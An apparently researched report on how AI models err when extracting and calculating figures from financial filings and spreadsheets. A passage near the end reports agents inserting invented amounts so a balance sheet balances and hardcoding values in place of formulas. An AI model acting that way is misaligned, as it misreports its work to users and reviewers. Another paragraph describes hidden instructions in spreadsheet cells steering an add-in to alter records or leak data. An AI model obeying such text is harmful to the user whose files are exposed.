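| Period: wrong, outdated or not yet available | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic or sign, including broken accounting identities | 2 | 1.1% |

Several of the wrong answers used real figures. One agent had to explain how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. It opened the table of total income before tax instead of the one for income from continuing operations, and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Another agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

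The wording of a question can also fit more than one figure in the filing. When asked how significant Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment was, an agent divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The expected answer was 17.5%, the segment's share of the reportable segments' combined revenue. The agent had found both totals. A user who wanted the combined segment total used could have named it in the question.

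The 76.3% covers the whole source category, which includes evidence the agent never found and unsupported claims as well as "right number, wrong account" errors. Agents may also confuse periods more often than the 1.6% suggests, because the count records only one main cause for each answer.

The labels are uncertain because a single call to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified each answer and no human validated the results. Small differences between categories therefore mean little. The gap between 145 source errors and two errors of arithmetic or sign is so large that it would remain even if many labels were wrong, and it is consistent with the earlier finding that arithmetic now causes few of the mistakes. Rerunning an agent's calculation would have exposed very few of these 190 errors.

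### Comparing years and companies

To compare figures, a model must match each one to the right company and year. *Fin-RATE* tests this with 7,500 questions about the filings of 43 companies. A third of the questions need one passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. In the main experiment, the models received the passages that contained the answer, so failed searches could not have caused their errors.

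On average, the 17 models correctly answered 28.8% of single-passage questions, 14.4% of questions comparing years and 10.1% of questions comparing companies. (The paper's abstract gives the two declines in the opposite order.) Human experts also did worse on comparisons, but their scores fell only from 92.4% to 85.9% across years and 82.7% across companies.

GPT-5 with web search was an exception to the steep average decline. It scored between 43% and 44% on all three kinds of question, so comparisons did not lower its accuracy. Most of the other models were smaller or older, and the whole set dates mainly from 2025, so the average decline is weak evidence about current leading models.

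Some of the errors are clear cases of attaching information to the wrong year or company. In one answer, a model recalled two percentages correctly, 70% and 65%, but swapped the years 2022 and 2023, which reversed the direction of the change. In another, it credited one company with another's improvement in cash and mixed 2021 data into an analysis of 2020. But many of the questions concern text, such as descriptions of business risks, and wrong periods made up only about 5% of the errors in questions covering several years. A more common error was to summarise each year separately when the question asked for a trend.

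The search method also affects which year's evidence the model receives. For questions that span different years, a search that matches exact words found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a search by similarity of meaning. Annual reports from the same company often contain nearly identical paragraphs, and the year may be the main difference between them. For comparisons between companies, the search by meaning did better, but it found evidence for several companies in only 23.8% of cases, and a model cannot make the comparison with evidence for only one company.

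### One label, several possible figures

A single report can contain several figures with the same label. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* introduces FinIndices, a test based on the full statements of Chinese listed companies. These companies publish consolidated statements, which treat the parent and its subsidiaries as one business, and separate statements for the parent company alone. Both sets have rows for revenue, profit and assets. The test gives a model both sets, with the parent-company statements as distractors, so the model has to use the statement's title as well as the row label.

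A model can also pick the wrong equity figure within the consolidated balance sheet. Total equity includes outside investors' stakes in subsidiaries, while another line gives only the part that belongs to the parent's shareholders. When a question about one company's tangible net assets required the shareholders' figure, a model started from total equity and arrived at 998 million yuan instead of 970 million. It also left out some required deductions, so the choice of equity figure does not explain the whole difference.

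Periods are just as easy to confuse, because interim reports in the test give cumulative figures. Suppose revenue is 100 in the first-quarter report, 220 in the half-year report and 360 in the nine-month report. Revenue for the third quarter alone is 360 − 220 = 140. A model that answers 360 when asked for third-quarter revenue has used the correct report and row, but its figure covers nine months instead of three.

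Calculating fourth-quarter growth requires subtracting the nine-month figure from the annual figure for both years. One question asked how much a company's operating cash flow had grown in the fourth quarter of 2023, but supplied only annual figures of about 105.9 million yuan for 2023 and 4.6 million for 2022. These give growth of nearly 2,200% for the whole year. The nine-month figures were missing, so the correct response was that the information was insufficient. American filings pose a similar problem, because companies file no separate quarterly report for the fourth quarter. On NumTrace's questions about fourth-quarter figures, DeepSeek's binding was right for 80.3% of its scored numbers, compared with 98.1% for earnings per share.

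Balance sheets can cause a similar error because they usually show figures for the latest date beside those for the start of the year, while a growth rate may need the same date one year earlier. The Gemini model mentioned earlier took opening balances from the neighbouring column, so it reported that one company's net assets had fallen by 3.25% instead of the correct 4.22%.

The FinIndices scores measure choosing the right figures together with accounting knowledge, calculation and formatting, and the paper gives no separate error rate for confusing parent-company and consolidated figures. The researchers asked each question once with the formula and once without it, so the scores do show how much providing the formula helps.

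| Share of answers correct | Single figure, no formula | Single figure, with formula | Whole table, no formula | Whole table, with formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.8% | 78.5% | 38.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 77.3% | 34.2% | 66.9% |

The whole-table scores probably understate how accurate the individual figures were, because one wrong value made the entire table count as wrong. The average table had nearly eight values, so a model that got each one right 88% of the time would complete fewer than 40% of the tables without a mistake, if the errors were independent. But the scoring was the same with and without the formula, so it cannot explain why results improved with the formula. The gain came partly from knowing how to calculate the result and partly from knowing which rows to use.

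### Writing the binding into the question

A user can remove much of the ambiguity by naming all five parts of the binding. The question "What was Apple's revenue?" leaves the year and the scope open. The user would do better to ask for Apple Inc.'s total net sales, for all products and services, in the consolidated income statement for the fiscal year ended 27 September 2025, in millions of US dollars. The answer should give 416,161 with the row label, the column heading, the words "in millions" from the table and the name of the filing.

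| Part of the binding | Write into the question | Demand with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The full name of the company, manager or group | The name of every filer whose figures the answer uses |
| Concept | The exact item, or a formula that says what to include | The printed row label, and the XBRL concept if there is one |
| Period | The end date and the length, such as "the three months to 30 September, not the year to date" | The column heading and the date of the filing |
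| Unit | The currency and scale | The number as printed, the table's own statement of scale, and the converted number |
| Scope | Consolidated or parent company only; the whole business or one segment | The title of the statement and any segment, product or group it covers |

The user needs these details for every input to a ratio or growth rate. In the Walmart and Tesla comparison, showing the two dates side by side would have made the mistake obvious.

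*FinFIRST* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for financial information, uses similar criteria. It checks whether each figure has the right entity, period, unit and definition, and whether the source is authoritative and valid for the date in question. It favours the company's or investor's own documents.

A precise question is not enough on its own. Models still made the errors described above, even though the Point72 question said which firms to include and NumTrace required an entity, concept and period for every line quoted. Requiring these details is useful because a reader or a program can compare them with the question. For the Take-Two holding, the answer should list each firm in the group, its number of shares and the row they came from. If the answer lists only one firm, with 256 shares, the reader can see that it is incomplete and ask for the group's other reports.

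The user should also ask whether the filer has since amended the report. On Form 13F, one type of amendment replaces the earlier rows and another adds new holdings to them. A model that adds a replacement to the original report counts shares twice, and one that treats additional holdings as a replacement loses everything in the original report. The answer should list each amendment and its type.

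## Calculating a figure the table does not print

Filings include totals but few of the ratios and growth rates that analysts want. A system that has found the right figures still has to choose a formula, put each figure in the right part of it, calculate, and state the result with the right sign and scale. The result is harder to check than a copied figure because the filing has no cell to compare it with.

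Guan and colleagues sorted a set of wrong answers by cause and found that wrong definitions or methods caused far more of them than arithmetic or sign errors did. These examples use Apple's figures.

| Fault | Correct calculation | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Research spending as a share of sales: 34,550 ÷ 416,161 = 0.083, or 8.3% | 0.083% |
| Sign | Change in income tax: 20,719 − 29,749 = −9,030, a fall of 30.4% | A rise of 30.4% |
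| Rounding | Growth in research spending: 34,550 ÷ 31,370 − 1 = 10.1% | 12.9%, from 35 ÷ 31 after rounding to whole billions |
| Formula | Tax rate: tax ÷ income before tax = 20,719 ÷ 132,729 = 15.6% | 18.5%, from dividing by net income |

The order of the steps can matter too. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,238 finance problems, includes one about a hedge fund that turns $120 million into $162 million in a year. The fund charges a management fee of 2% of the year-end value, and then 20% of any gain above a 5% hurdle after deducting that fee. The management fee is $3.24 million, which leaves $158.76 million. That is $32.76 million above the hurdle value of $126 million, so the second fee is $6.55 million and the investors gain $32.21 million. A model that uses the same inputs and percentages but calculates the second fee before deducting the first gets a gain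 of $31.56 million.

### A wrong sign and a disputed denominator

One agent in Guan and colleagues' collection had to explain how Citibank's pension expense responds to lower interest rates. It correctly calculated the change as −27 + 21 = −6, in millions of dollars, but reported this decrease as a $6 million increase. Rerunning the calculation would not reveal the error, so the check has to compare the sign of the result with the word "increase" in the answer.

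Some tests would also miss this error. Tang and colleagues note that the marking for FinanceMath, an older set of problems, ignored units and signs. Such marking would treat an increase of 6 and a decrease of 6 as the same answer.

The Caterpillar error described earlier is less clear-cut. The agent divided one segment's revenue by the company's total revenue, which gives 19.1%, instead of by the reportable segments' combined revenue, which gives 17.5%. The segments' combined revenue is therefore about 9% larger than the company's (19.1 ÷ 17.5 = 1.09). Such a gap usually arises because segments sell to one another and the consolidated total leaves those sales out.

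Each denominator has an argument in its favour. The segments' shares of combined segment revenue add up to 100%, while their shares of the company total add up to about 109%, which would look odd in a pie chart. But the company total is the revenue figure that most readers know, and the question was only how "significant" the segment was. The answer "19.1% of consolidated revenue" would be true and useful, but "19.1%" alone is a problem because a reader may compare it with another company's share calculated on the other basis.

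### Hidden numbers in annual reports

*FAITH*, the test in which models restore hidden numbers, measures how often they get such figures right when they have the tables in front of them. Zhang and colleagues took sentences from the part of the annual report in which managers discuss the year's results, and hid one number at a time. The models received the tables, the text that introduces each table, and the sentences before and after the gap. A hidden number had to meet three conditions:

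- **Uniqueness:** only one answer fits. "Revenue increased by ___" could take a percentage or an amount in dollars, so the researchers added a hint about which one they wanted.
- **Consistency:** the hidden number agrees with the tables. If a table reports operating income of $500 million and the sentence gives $500 thousand, a model that reads the table correctly would lose the point.
- **Answerability:** the model can work out the number from what it receives. A growth rate needs the figures for both years.

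Financial experts judged 1,124 numbers from nine companies and found 300 answerable, and these form the pilot set. For the main set, three models replaced the experts, and the researchers kept a number only if all three classified it as answerable. This rule worked well on the pilot data, where the experts had also accepted 276 of the 287 numbers that all three models accepted. The main set has 2,406 numbers from 453 large American companies in the S&P 500 index.

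The scoring allows for different ways of writing a number, so "$1,230 million" matches "USD 1.23 billion". If the answer and the filing differ in precision, the program rounds both to the lower precision before comparing them.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish four types of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of four of the 16 models on the main set.

| Type of reasoning | Numbers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
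|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct lookup: copy one cell | 1,606 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 34.7% |
| Comparative: one item across periods or categories, such as growth | 635 | 94.0% | 82.6% | 90.4% | 40.9% |
| Bivariate: two items, such as a ratio | 135 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Multivariate: three or more items, or several steps | 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| All | 2,406 | 91.9% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 37.0% |

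Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning gets harder, and they warn of error rates of 10–20% in multi-step calculations even for the best models. That range comes from the multivariate row, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got one of ten answers wrong and Claude Sonnet 4 got two wrong. In the other three rows, Gemini's accuracy rises with difficulty. Nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 56% and nearly 100%. The pilot set has only eight numbers that need multi-step calculation, of which Gemini restored six, and Claude and GPT-4.1 three each. Multi-step calculations are probably harder, but 18 cases are too few to show by how much.

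The Claude column is also inconsistent. Its four scores average about 92% when weighted by the number of cases, but the table gives an overall score of 95.6%. The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of the other three models, so at least one of Claude's figures must be wrong. If the error is in the overall score, Claude and Gemini performed practically equally.

Twenty of the 2,406 numbers have no type. The researchers assigned types in the main set by prompting the models that answered correctly to describe their reasoning, so these 20 are apparently numbers that no model restored. The rows for the four types therefore leave out the hardest cases. The unanimity rule also removes difficult numbers, since it would have dropped 24 of the 300 that the experts considered answerable.

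Newer models have superseded all of these, which date from 2025 or earlier, but the kinds of error are more lasting than the rates. Zhang and colleagues count the scale error, such as "$150" for "$150 million", among the most significant. Correcting it alone would raise Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. They describe the 37.0% as accuracy on values, but their results list it as overall accuracy and give 40.9% for values, so the gain may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Even so, a large share of this model's failures came from a missing word that deterministic code could have supplied from the table's heading.

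### The Mohawk Commons calculation

Working out a single hidden figure can take a lot of reasoning. In one example sentence, a property fund, Fund V, bought 90% of a venture for a hidden amount, and the venture then bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. The hidden amount is $20.2 million.

Ninety per cent of $62.1 million is $55.9 million, and this is what GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered. They overlooked the mortgage. The venture borrowed part of the price, so the fund had to pay for only 90% of the rest. The sentence does not mention the loan, but a table in the report lists a debt of $7.2 million for Mohawk Commons beside an ownership share of 18.1%. The $7.2 million is the reporting company's proportionate part of the loan, so the whole loan is larger:

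total debt = 7.2 ÷ 0.181 = 39.8

equity = 62.1 − 39.8 = 22.3

Fund V's payment = 0.90 × 22.3 = 20.1

The result is $20.1 million, while the filing reports $20.2 million. Rounding in the inputs explains the gap. A printed 7.2 can stand for anything from 7.15 to 7.25, and that alone means the payment could be anywhere from $19.8 million to $20.3 million. If the company's part of the loan was $7.18 million, for example, the payment comes to $20.2 million.

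Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to answer $20.2 million, and it did so partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues report that it calculated the total debt as 39.7, although 7.2 ÷ 0.181 is 39.78. Cutting off the last digit instead of rounding it raised the equity to 22.4 and the payment to 20.16, which rounds to 20.2. A program that kept every digit would have answered 20.1, and *FAITH* would have marked it wrong.

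Whether 20.1 counts as correct therefore depends on the margin of error a marker allows. It is about 0.5% below the filing's figure, so Tang and colleagues, who accept a difference of up to 0.2%, would reject it, while some older tests that accept up to 1% would not. A better margin for a calculated figure is one based on how its inputs were rounded. Here, that margin includes both 20.1 and 20.2, and 55.9 is far outside it.

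### Calculating in text or with a program

A model can calculate a figure by writing out the steps in words and numbers and producing each intermediate result itself, as the models in *FAITH* did. It can also write a short program for a computer to run, a method called program-of-thought. For the growth in Apple's research spending, the program would be `34550 / 31370 - 1`. The model still chooses the inputs and the formula, but the computer does the division.

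Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on problems of different difficulty. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them using 14 financial indicators from 95 annual reports of Chinese liquor companies. *FinMMR* (2025) covers problems that also require the model to read images.

| Task | Model | In text | With a program |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tang and colleagues, 238 hard problems | GPT-4o | 65.6% | 83.6% |
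| | OpenAI o1 | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, indicators that combine two statements | GPT-oss-120B | 42.1% | 59.8% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, copying one printed figure | GPT-oss-120B | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 68.4% |
| *FinMMR*, hard problems with images | Average of the models | 36.2% | 37.6% |

Programs help most when a problem has many steps. They made almost no difference on Tang and colleagues' easy problems, where GPT-4o's score rose from 86.8% to 88.1% and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. When the task was only to copy a figure, using a program gave the smaller Qwen model another chance to make a mistake. If many errors on *FinMMR* come from misreading the image, that would help explain the small gain there, because a program does not correct a misread number.

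The program method tested by Zhao and colleagues makes the model list its inputs and formulas first, and lets it repair a program that crashes, up to three times. Their comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of running code, and some of the gain may come from the list. On the quick ratio, which is current assets minus inventory, divided by current liabilities, Qwen3-235B rose from 49.5% to 81.1%. Zhao and colleagues think that defining each variable kept the model from leaving out the inventory subtraction. But GPT-oss-120B fell from 55.8% to 40.0% on the same ratio, so the benefit depends on the model.

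Tang and colleagues also tried splitting the work between two models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.2% on the hard problems when it calculated in text, and 87.8% when it did the reasoning and a second model wrote the program.

Most of the models in these comparisons are now old, and many current systems run code without being asked. GPT-5 still did worse at calculating than at checking in a newer test of 19 models, reported in *From Comprehension to Reasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It scored 88.3 for checking a statement against a database of Chinese company data, 72.8 for calculating an indicator, and 68.5 for applying an analyst's rule. These scores also give credit for using the right rows and fields, so they are not simply percentages of correct answers.

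### What a successful run proves

A program can run without an error and still give a wrong answer because its instructions are wrong. For example, the line `62.1 * 0.90` runs but gives the wrong payment for Mohawk Commons.

Two of Zhao and colleagues' indicators make the same point with many more cases. Receivable days measure how long customers take to pay, and inventory days measure how long goods stay in stock:

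receivable days = 365 ÷ (revenue ÷ average receivables)

inventory days = 365 ÷ (cost of goods sold ÷ average inventory)

Receivable days and inventory days take the same arithmetic, which is to average two balances and then divide twice. With programs, GPT-oss-120B got 68.4% of the receivable days right but only 25.3% of the inventory days. Running the programs cannot have caused this difference, so the model must have used different inputs or a different definition from those behind the reference answers, for example a different line for costs.

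Tang and colleagues examined 80 wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 had produced using programs. They attributed 32 to calculation errors, 21 to a wrong formula, 20 to a misunderstanding of the problem and 7 to wrongly extracted numbers. Calculation errors included mistakes in rounding, unit conversion, percentage formats and signs as well as arithmetic. For example, a program can divide correctly but return 0.083 when the question asks for a percentage. Answers were also marked wrong if they were off by more than 0.2%. The number of calculation errors therefore does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that code removes most arithmetic mistakes.

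Some of these faults are easy to detect automatically. Guan and colleagues' checking program reruns the agent's calculation and compares the result with the stated answer. If the two differ by a factor of 100 and the question did not ask for a percentage, the program reports a scale error.

A wrong formula is harder to detect, because the checker needs a definition to compare it with. Guan and colleagues use a list of standard definitions, but a definition in the question takes priority. One question defines a ratio as revenue divided by the average of two years' property, plant and equipment. The checker must look for that average in the agent's program, even if the standard ratio uses total assets. When a question gives no definition, like the one about Caterpillar, the checker has at most a standard definition to compare the formula with.

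Supplying the formula also prevents errors. Tang and colleagues built a library of 3,133 expert-reviewed financial formulas, written as short functions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.6% with this library. A finance department could keep a smaller library with its own definitions of the twenty or thirty ratios it uses. The system would then choose a function by name and fill in the inputs, so two analysts who ask for "return on equity" would get the same calculation.

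For any calculated figure, the user should ask for the formula in words, each input with its source, the unrounded result and the rounded answer. In the Citibank case, this record would show −6 next to the word "increase".

### Live formulas in a spreadsheet

In a spreadsheet, the model can write a formula that refers to other cells and leave the calculation to the spreadsheet program. Suppose research spending is in row 5, with 2025 in column B, 2024 in column C and 2023 in column D. The growth rate is then `=B5/C5-1`. If someone corrects the figure in B5, the growth rate changes with it. A reader who clicks on the cell can also see where the result comes from. If the model wrote `=B5/D5-1` by mistake, the result would be 15.5%, which is growth over two years, and the reader could spot the error from the reference to column D.

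These advantages disappear if the model types the result into the cell instead, a practice called hardcoding. *MBABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on finance tasks in spreadsheets, shows an extreme case. Claude's Excel add-in had to calculate revenue as the number of orders times the price, but it hardcoded the entire financial model. The numbers may all be right at first, but a user who later changes the price will see the same revenue as before. The Excel add-ins hardcoded most on the harder tasks, and they did worse overall than the same models in their ordinary chat interface.

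*FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that two agents also often replaced formulas with fixed values, although they were good at extracting information from documents. More dangerously, they often inserted implausible, invented amounts to make a balance sheet balance when the task required it. Such a sheet would pass a check that assets equal liabilities plus equity. A reviewer has to look for the typed-in number, which is easier if the spreadsheet program highlights every cell without a formula in a calculated row.

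Building a complete workbook is much harder than writing one formula. On *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of business spreadsheet tasks, the best model completed 34.89% of the tasks correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 34% of the financial modelling tasks but only 12% of the debugging tasks, which required finding and repairing errors in an existing workbook. Stronger models have appeared since, so current scores are probably higher, but the gap between the two tasks is still a reason not to ask a model to find the mistakes in its own spreadsheet.

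Good instructions help somewhat. In *Using the Claude add-in for Excel*, an accountant tried out the add-in for ICAEW, the professional body of chartered accountants in England and Wales. The workbooks were easier to review when the accountant asked for separate inputs, calculations and outputs, and for built-in checks such as whether the balance sheet balances. The accountant still found one "improvement" to a circular reference (a formula that depends on its own result) that they could not yet explain.

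### What the vendors warn against

Software companies offer two kinds of AI in spreadsheets and give different warnings for each. An AI function is entered in a cell and fills it with the model's output. An assistant works in a side panel and can write ordinary formulas into the workbook.

Microsoft tried an AI function in Excel but dropped it, ending the preview on 14 September 2026, according to its support page *COPILOT Function*. The function's results could change over time even when the inputs stayed the same. During the preview, Microsoft told users to avoid the function for numerical calculations and for looking up data in a workbook, and to use Excel's own formulas for any task that needs accuracy or reproducibility. It also advised against using AI output for financial reporting.

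Results that the function had already calculated remain in old workbooks, but a cell that recalculates now shows the error #NAME?. A finance department that took part in the preview should search its files for the function and replace any figure that depends on it, since nobody can reproduce the original result.

Google Sheets still has an AI function, which Google says returns only text. Google also warns that its AI features may be inaccurate and that users should not rely on them as financial advice. The function does not alert users when the data in its prompt change, so a cell can show a result based on last quarter's figures after someone has entered this quarter's.

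The warnings for spreadsheet assistants are more about reviewing their work than about arithmetic. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* gives the strictest warning, advising users to avoid Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance and to verify its formulas before relying on them. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* presents the add-in as a tool for financial analysis and modelling, but does not recommend it for audit-critical calculations without verification or for final client documents without human review. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* asks users to review formulas, calculations and changed cells, and to copy an important file before the assistant edits it.

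OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel* argues that teams can trace assumptions and audit formulas because the calculations run in Excel itself. That is true where the assistant has written formulas, but a hardcoded number has no formula to audit. Vendors also have legal reasons to warn broadly, and none of these pages gives an error rate. Independent tests support the warnings, however. Ravnik and colleagues concluded that none of the ten model configurations they tried on fund spreadsheets was accurate enough for unsupervised use.

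Anthropic also warns that a spreadsheet from outside the user's company can contain hidden instructions in its cells, formulas or comments, and that the model may follow them as if they came from the user. In its tests, Anthropic found rare situations in which such instructions could make the add-in change financial records or send out confidential data. It therefore advises against using the add-in with files from untrusted sources, including downloaded templates and supplier files.

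## Figures with no source: invention, refusal and signals of doubt

Besides miscalculating from figures in a filing, language models can give a figure that has no basis in it. Suppose a user uploads Apple's annual report and asks what it spent on research in 2025, but the upload fails and only the question reaches the model. The model should reply that it has no document, but it may instead give the 2024 figure from its training data, $31,370 million, or invent one.

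Sometimes an AI system is given the right document, but the figure isn't in it. SEC rules let a company omit a column from its table of executives' deferred pay if it has nothing to report there, so the correct answer to some NumTrace questions is that the company does not report the item. Zhu and colleagues also included 16 questions about proxy statements that have no deferred pay table.

A question can also have a false premise, such as "Why did Apple's research spending fall in 2025?" when spending rose by 10%. A model that answers without correcting the premise has to invent a reason for the fall.

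In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models financial questions together with empty, degraded or irrelevant documents. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test based on Korean financial conversations, divides errors into five types. Four occur when the documents contain enough evidence for an answer, and the fifth, fabrication, occurs when they do not.

### Why a model answers anyway

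A language model generates its answer one token at a time, based on how likely each token is to follow the text so far. After "Apple's research spending in 2025 was $", the most likely next token is a digit, whether or not the input contains the figure. A table with the figure makes the correct digits much more likely, but without it the model can still produce digits, often in a plausible range.

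Training can teach a model to refuse, but common scoring rules discourage it. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while a refusal scores zero, so a model trained to maximise such a score learns to guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, the average score for answering is

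p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of three points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Financial tests often include no questions that a model would be right to refuse. For instance, Zhang and colleagues hid only numbers that a model could work out from the tables.

A user can partly offset this habit by stating in the question that "not reported" is an acceptable answer. It also helps to distinguish "the filing does not report this" from "the passages I received do not contain this", because only the second calls for another search. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their reference answers, marking 84 fields as not reported and another 26 as not found, because a company may have reported a figure even if the XBRL tag is missing.

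### Bing's summary of Gap's results

The best-known early case is Microsoft's demonstration of its Bing chatbot in February 2023. An executive asked the chatbot for the main points of the latest earnings report from the clothing company Gap, then for a comparison with its competitor Lululemon. The answer looked professional, but the researcher Dmitri Brereton checked it against the companies' reports and found many wrong figures. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023), published in Fortune, describes some of them, and the AI Incident Database has a copy of Brereton's analysis.

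| Item | Bing's answer | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, sales forecast for the next quarter | Growth in the low double digits | A fall in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19% (19.4% adjusted) |
| Lululemon, diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

The results release from Gap Inc. (2022) confirms the corrections for Gap. It also gives cash of $679 million and inventory of $3.04 billion, both of which Bing got wrong.

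Gap's release contains two operating margins, 4.6% as reported and 3.9% after adjustments for a property sale and some write-downs. Bing's figure of 5.9% for the adjusted margin matches neither, so this was not a "right number, wrong account" error, as giving 4.6% would have been. On sales of $4.04 billion, a 5.9% margin would require operating income of about $238 million, but Gap reported $186 million, or $156 million after the adjustments. Brereton likewise found that Lululemon's supposed gross margin of 58.7% did not appear in the company's document.

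Bing's answers could be unreliable even when they cited sources. According to Gordon, CNN found that Bing attributed information to sources that did not contain it. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview and would use feedback to improve the system.

Newer models are much better at noticing that a figure is missing. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* uses 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a metric that is not in the document. In the results updated in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 100% when working as an agent, GPT-5.5 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. However, a model that refused every question would also get a perfect score on a test of missing metrics.

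### PHANTOM: finding wrong answers in long filings

A company could use an LLM judge to compare each answer with the filing before anyone sees it. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, measures how well models do this. Each model receives a question, a passage from a filing and an answer, and has to decide whether the passage supports the answer.

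The benchmark described in *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses passages of about 500 tokens from annual reports, reports of current events, mutual fund documents and proxy statements. Llama-3.3-70B wrote both a faithful and a hallucinated answer to each question, and human experts validated a subset. The original passage was then placed at the beginning, middle or end of a longer stretch of real filing text, from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, to test whether its position affected the judge.

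Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a post on an accounting software company's blog, reports the main scores. They use F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, with recall R, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

On the short passages, Llama-3.3-70B scored highest at 0.916, but its result is probably inflated because it had also written the answers. Qwen3-30B came next among the models Thrift lists, scoring 0.882 when it reasoned before deciding and 0.848 when it did not. The higher score was above that of every closed model in the test. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters did only slightly better than random guessing. All models did worse as the text grew longer. Further training on PHANTOM's examples considerably improved open models.

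Some of the scores may have little to do with reading the filing. In 15,443 pairs of answers, Chen and colleagues found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, and half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. Without reading the filing, a program that flagged every answer of at least 28 words would therefore catch all the hallucinations and wrongly flag at most half of the faithful answers. Its F1 score on these pairs would be at least 0.80.

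PHANTOM also provides limited evidence about invented figures, because it classified 81.3% of the wrong answers as misrepresentations of the source and only 17.9% as information that the source cannot confirm.

The evidence on length is mixed. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) supports PHANTOM's finding, since every detector in that comparison lost between 0.09 and 0.23 in F1 on texts longer than 5,000 characters. However, Chen and colleagues created new wrong answers to PHANTOM's questions, and their detector missed 19–24% of these at every length. One possible reason is that the detector did not have to find the evidence in a long text. The improved version receives the correct answer along with the filing, and the original may have too.

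Because of that help, the improved detector's 95.6% accuracy is also a limited guide to everyday use, where nobody has the correct answer yet. About 89% of the test answers were hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every answer would have been about 89% accurate, compared with 80.2% for the original detector.

The kind of error mattered more than length. The original detector missed 6.8% of the answers with an altered number, but 46.8% of those written in PHANTOM's own style, which tend to be long insertions. A number that is only slightly wrong can still be hard to catch. The detector in *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found 90.2% of wrong claims overall but only 71.4% of those with a value within 5% of the true one. Misreading Apple's 34,550 as 35,540, a 2.9% difference, would fall in that range.

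### Reading a model's internal states

A detector can examine the model while it writes, rather than the finished answer. Wang (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* on questions about real filings, using three open models with eight or nine billion parameters. Each model answered every question eight more times, and an answer counted as confident if all eight repeats agreed with it.

Confidence was a poor guarantee. On FinQA, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

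Wang's detector, called a probe, reads the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model holds for each token and updates at every layer. The probe takes these lists from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and averages them over all the tokens of the answer. It then calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the averaged list, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A high score means the answer is probably correct.

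Wang trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong. A program labelled them by comparing each model's answers with the reference answers, accepting differences of up to 2% and certain differences of scale, such as 8.3 for 0.083. Wang divided about 6,100 FinQA questions into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. All questions about the same document stayed in the same part, so the probe was never tested on a document used to train it.

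The next table gives results as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. "Self-assessment" means the model receives its own answer as input and labels it true or false.

| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confident and wrong, share of all answers | 19% | 5% | 14% |
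| **All answers** | | | |
| Self-assessment | 0.692 | 0.703 | 0.657 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.651 | 0.820 | 0.724 |
| Probe | 0.786 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| **Confident answers only** | | | |
| Best signal from the model's output | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Probe, before the model answers | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe, over the whole answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

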